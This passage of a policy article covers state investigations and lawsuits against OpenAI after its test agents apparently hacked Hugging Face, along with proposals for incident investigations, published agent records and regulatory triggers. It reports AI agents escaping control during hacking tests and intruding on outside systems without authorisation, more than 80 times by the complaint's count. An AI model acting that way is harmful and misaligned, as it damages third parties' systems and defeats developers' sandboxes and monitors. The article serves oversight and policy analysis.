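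One of the 15, Alabama's Steve Marshall, then opened an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. His office announced a subpoena on August 24 and called the break-in an "AI lab leak" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The subpoena's 16 requests cover every unauthorised intrusion by an OpenAI model, with no time limit. The office also requested the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about the safety of any model test. Those people would be good witnesses, but some employees may hesitate to raise a concern if it could put their name in a government file.

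None of the requests mentions Alabama consumers, and The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* identifies this omission as an obvious ground for OpenAI to object. OpenAI had until September 14 to respond. California served its own subpoena on September 30. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware also issued one, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

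California sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also considers the company's conduct a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

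That gap is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, although it isn't clear how serious the other incidents were. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation and says the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI lab had found. Several other labs have had similar incidents, but that doesn't address the charge that OpenAI ignored its own warnings.

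The fines might be small. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the fines would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), but it could count violations in other ways and reach a much larger sum. The state is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which would probably matter more.

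Consumer law is poorly suited to models that are never released. A deception claim depends on what a company told the public, so a developer that promised nothing about its internal tests would be harder to sue than one that broke its promises. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on public statements or on release, but a court has yet to decide whether it applies. None of the state investigations appears to have produced formal findings by early December.

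Federal hacking law is also hard to apply. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a foreign state that did the same thing would likely have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act's main offences require someone to access a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended this attack.

### Investigations and published records

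METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would try to establish what drove an agent's behaviour, how it arose in training, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR thinks investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough investigations, they might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour changes.

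Clem Delangue of Hugging Face has a simpler proposal, a law requiring companies to publish the records of agents involved in such attacks, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Many more people could then look for mistakes, and it would be harder for a company to present a flattering summary.

Both proposals would apply equally to developers of open and closed models. METR's proposal would probably reveal more about causes, because a record of an attack doesn't show what the developer rewarded in training months earlier. It would also take longer. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower first study could establish the basic facts sooner. A law would also have to define the scope of an investigation in advance, since the outside investigators at OpenAI had agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or response.

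The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to Delangue's proposal. Before publishing the records of the July attack, OpenAI would have to remove working credentials, unpublished software flaws and the victims' private data. A broad publication rule could also give competitors the kind of reasoning that Anthropic says Chinese labs extracted from Claude.

Publication is still possible despite these problems, as Anthropic's release of the Mythos 5 transcript shows. A company could give regulators the full record immediately and publish an edited version after the victims have repaired their systems.

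Arnold and Llerena suggest several other ways to reduce the reporting burden. A company could send a brief notice during an incident and a fuller report afterwards, and include less urgent events in periodic reports. The law could also let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that developers that look hard for problems don't suffer for finding them. But confidentiality may keep the federal government from learning about a danger to national security, because some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal models.

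### Release, capability or use

If a law's duties begin only when a model is released, they don't cover a prototype that is never released, and they give companies some reason to keep their most capable models in-house. Amodei's proposal for testing before release has the same gap. Release is still an appealing trigger for legislators because it is easy to observe and is when most people first encounter a model. It also suits decisions about open weights, which a developer can't reverse.

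A rule could instead apply once a model reaches a certain capability, which would cover prototypes whatever the developer planned to do with them. But a developer has to test a model to find out how capable it is, and in July a hacking test went wrong. Legislators have mostly used the amount of computing in training as a substitute, since a developer knows that figure beforehand. This measure is crude because a smaller model with better training can be more dangerous than a larger one.

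The remaining option is a rule that applies when someone runs a capable model in a risky way, for example as an agent that can execute commands with its safeguards reduced. They would first have to check the sandbox and have a monitor that could stop the run. The 15 attorneys general asked for something similar when they told OpenAI to halt its hacking tests until it could control them.

| What triggers the duty | OpenAI's prototype | Open-weight developer testing before publication | Stranger testing a downloaded model |
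|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Not covered | Mostly not covered | Duties fall on the developer, not the stranger |
| Capability, or computing used in training | Covered | Covered | Duties fall on the developer, not the stranger |
| Running a capable model with safeguards reduced | Covered | Covered | Covered, but hard to enforce |

A rule of the last kind would have applied to OpenAI's ExploitGym runs in June, before the agents reached Hugging Face. It would also have covered the tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute. The main danger is that it would make useful safety tests slow and expensive, especially for universities and small companies, and that developers would then release models they understood less well. Limiting the rule to the most capable models would help, but as open-weight models improve, more people will be able to run a model that it covers.
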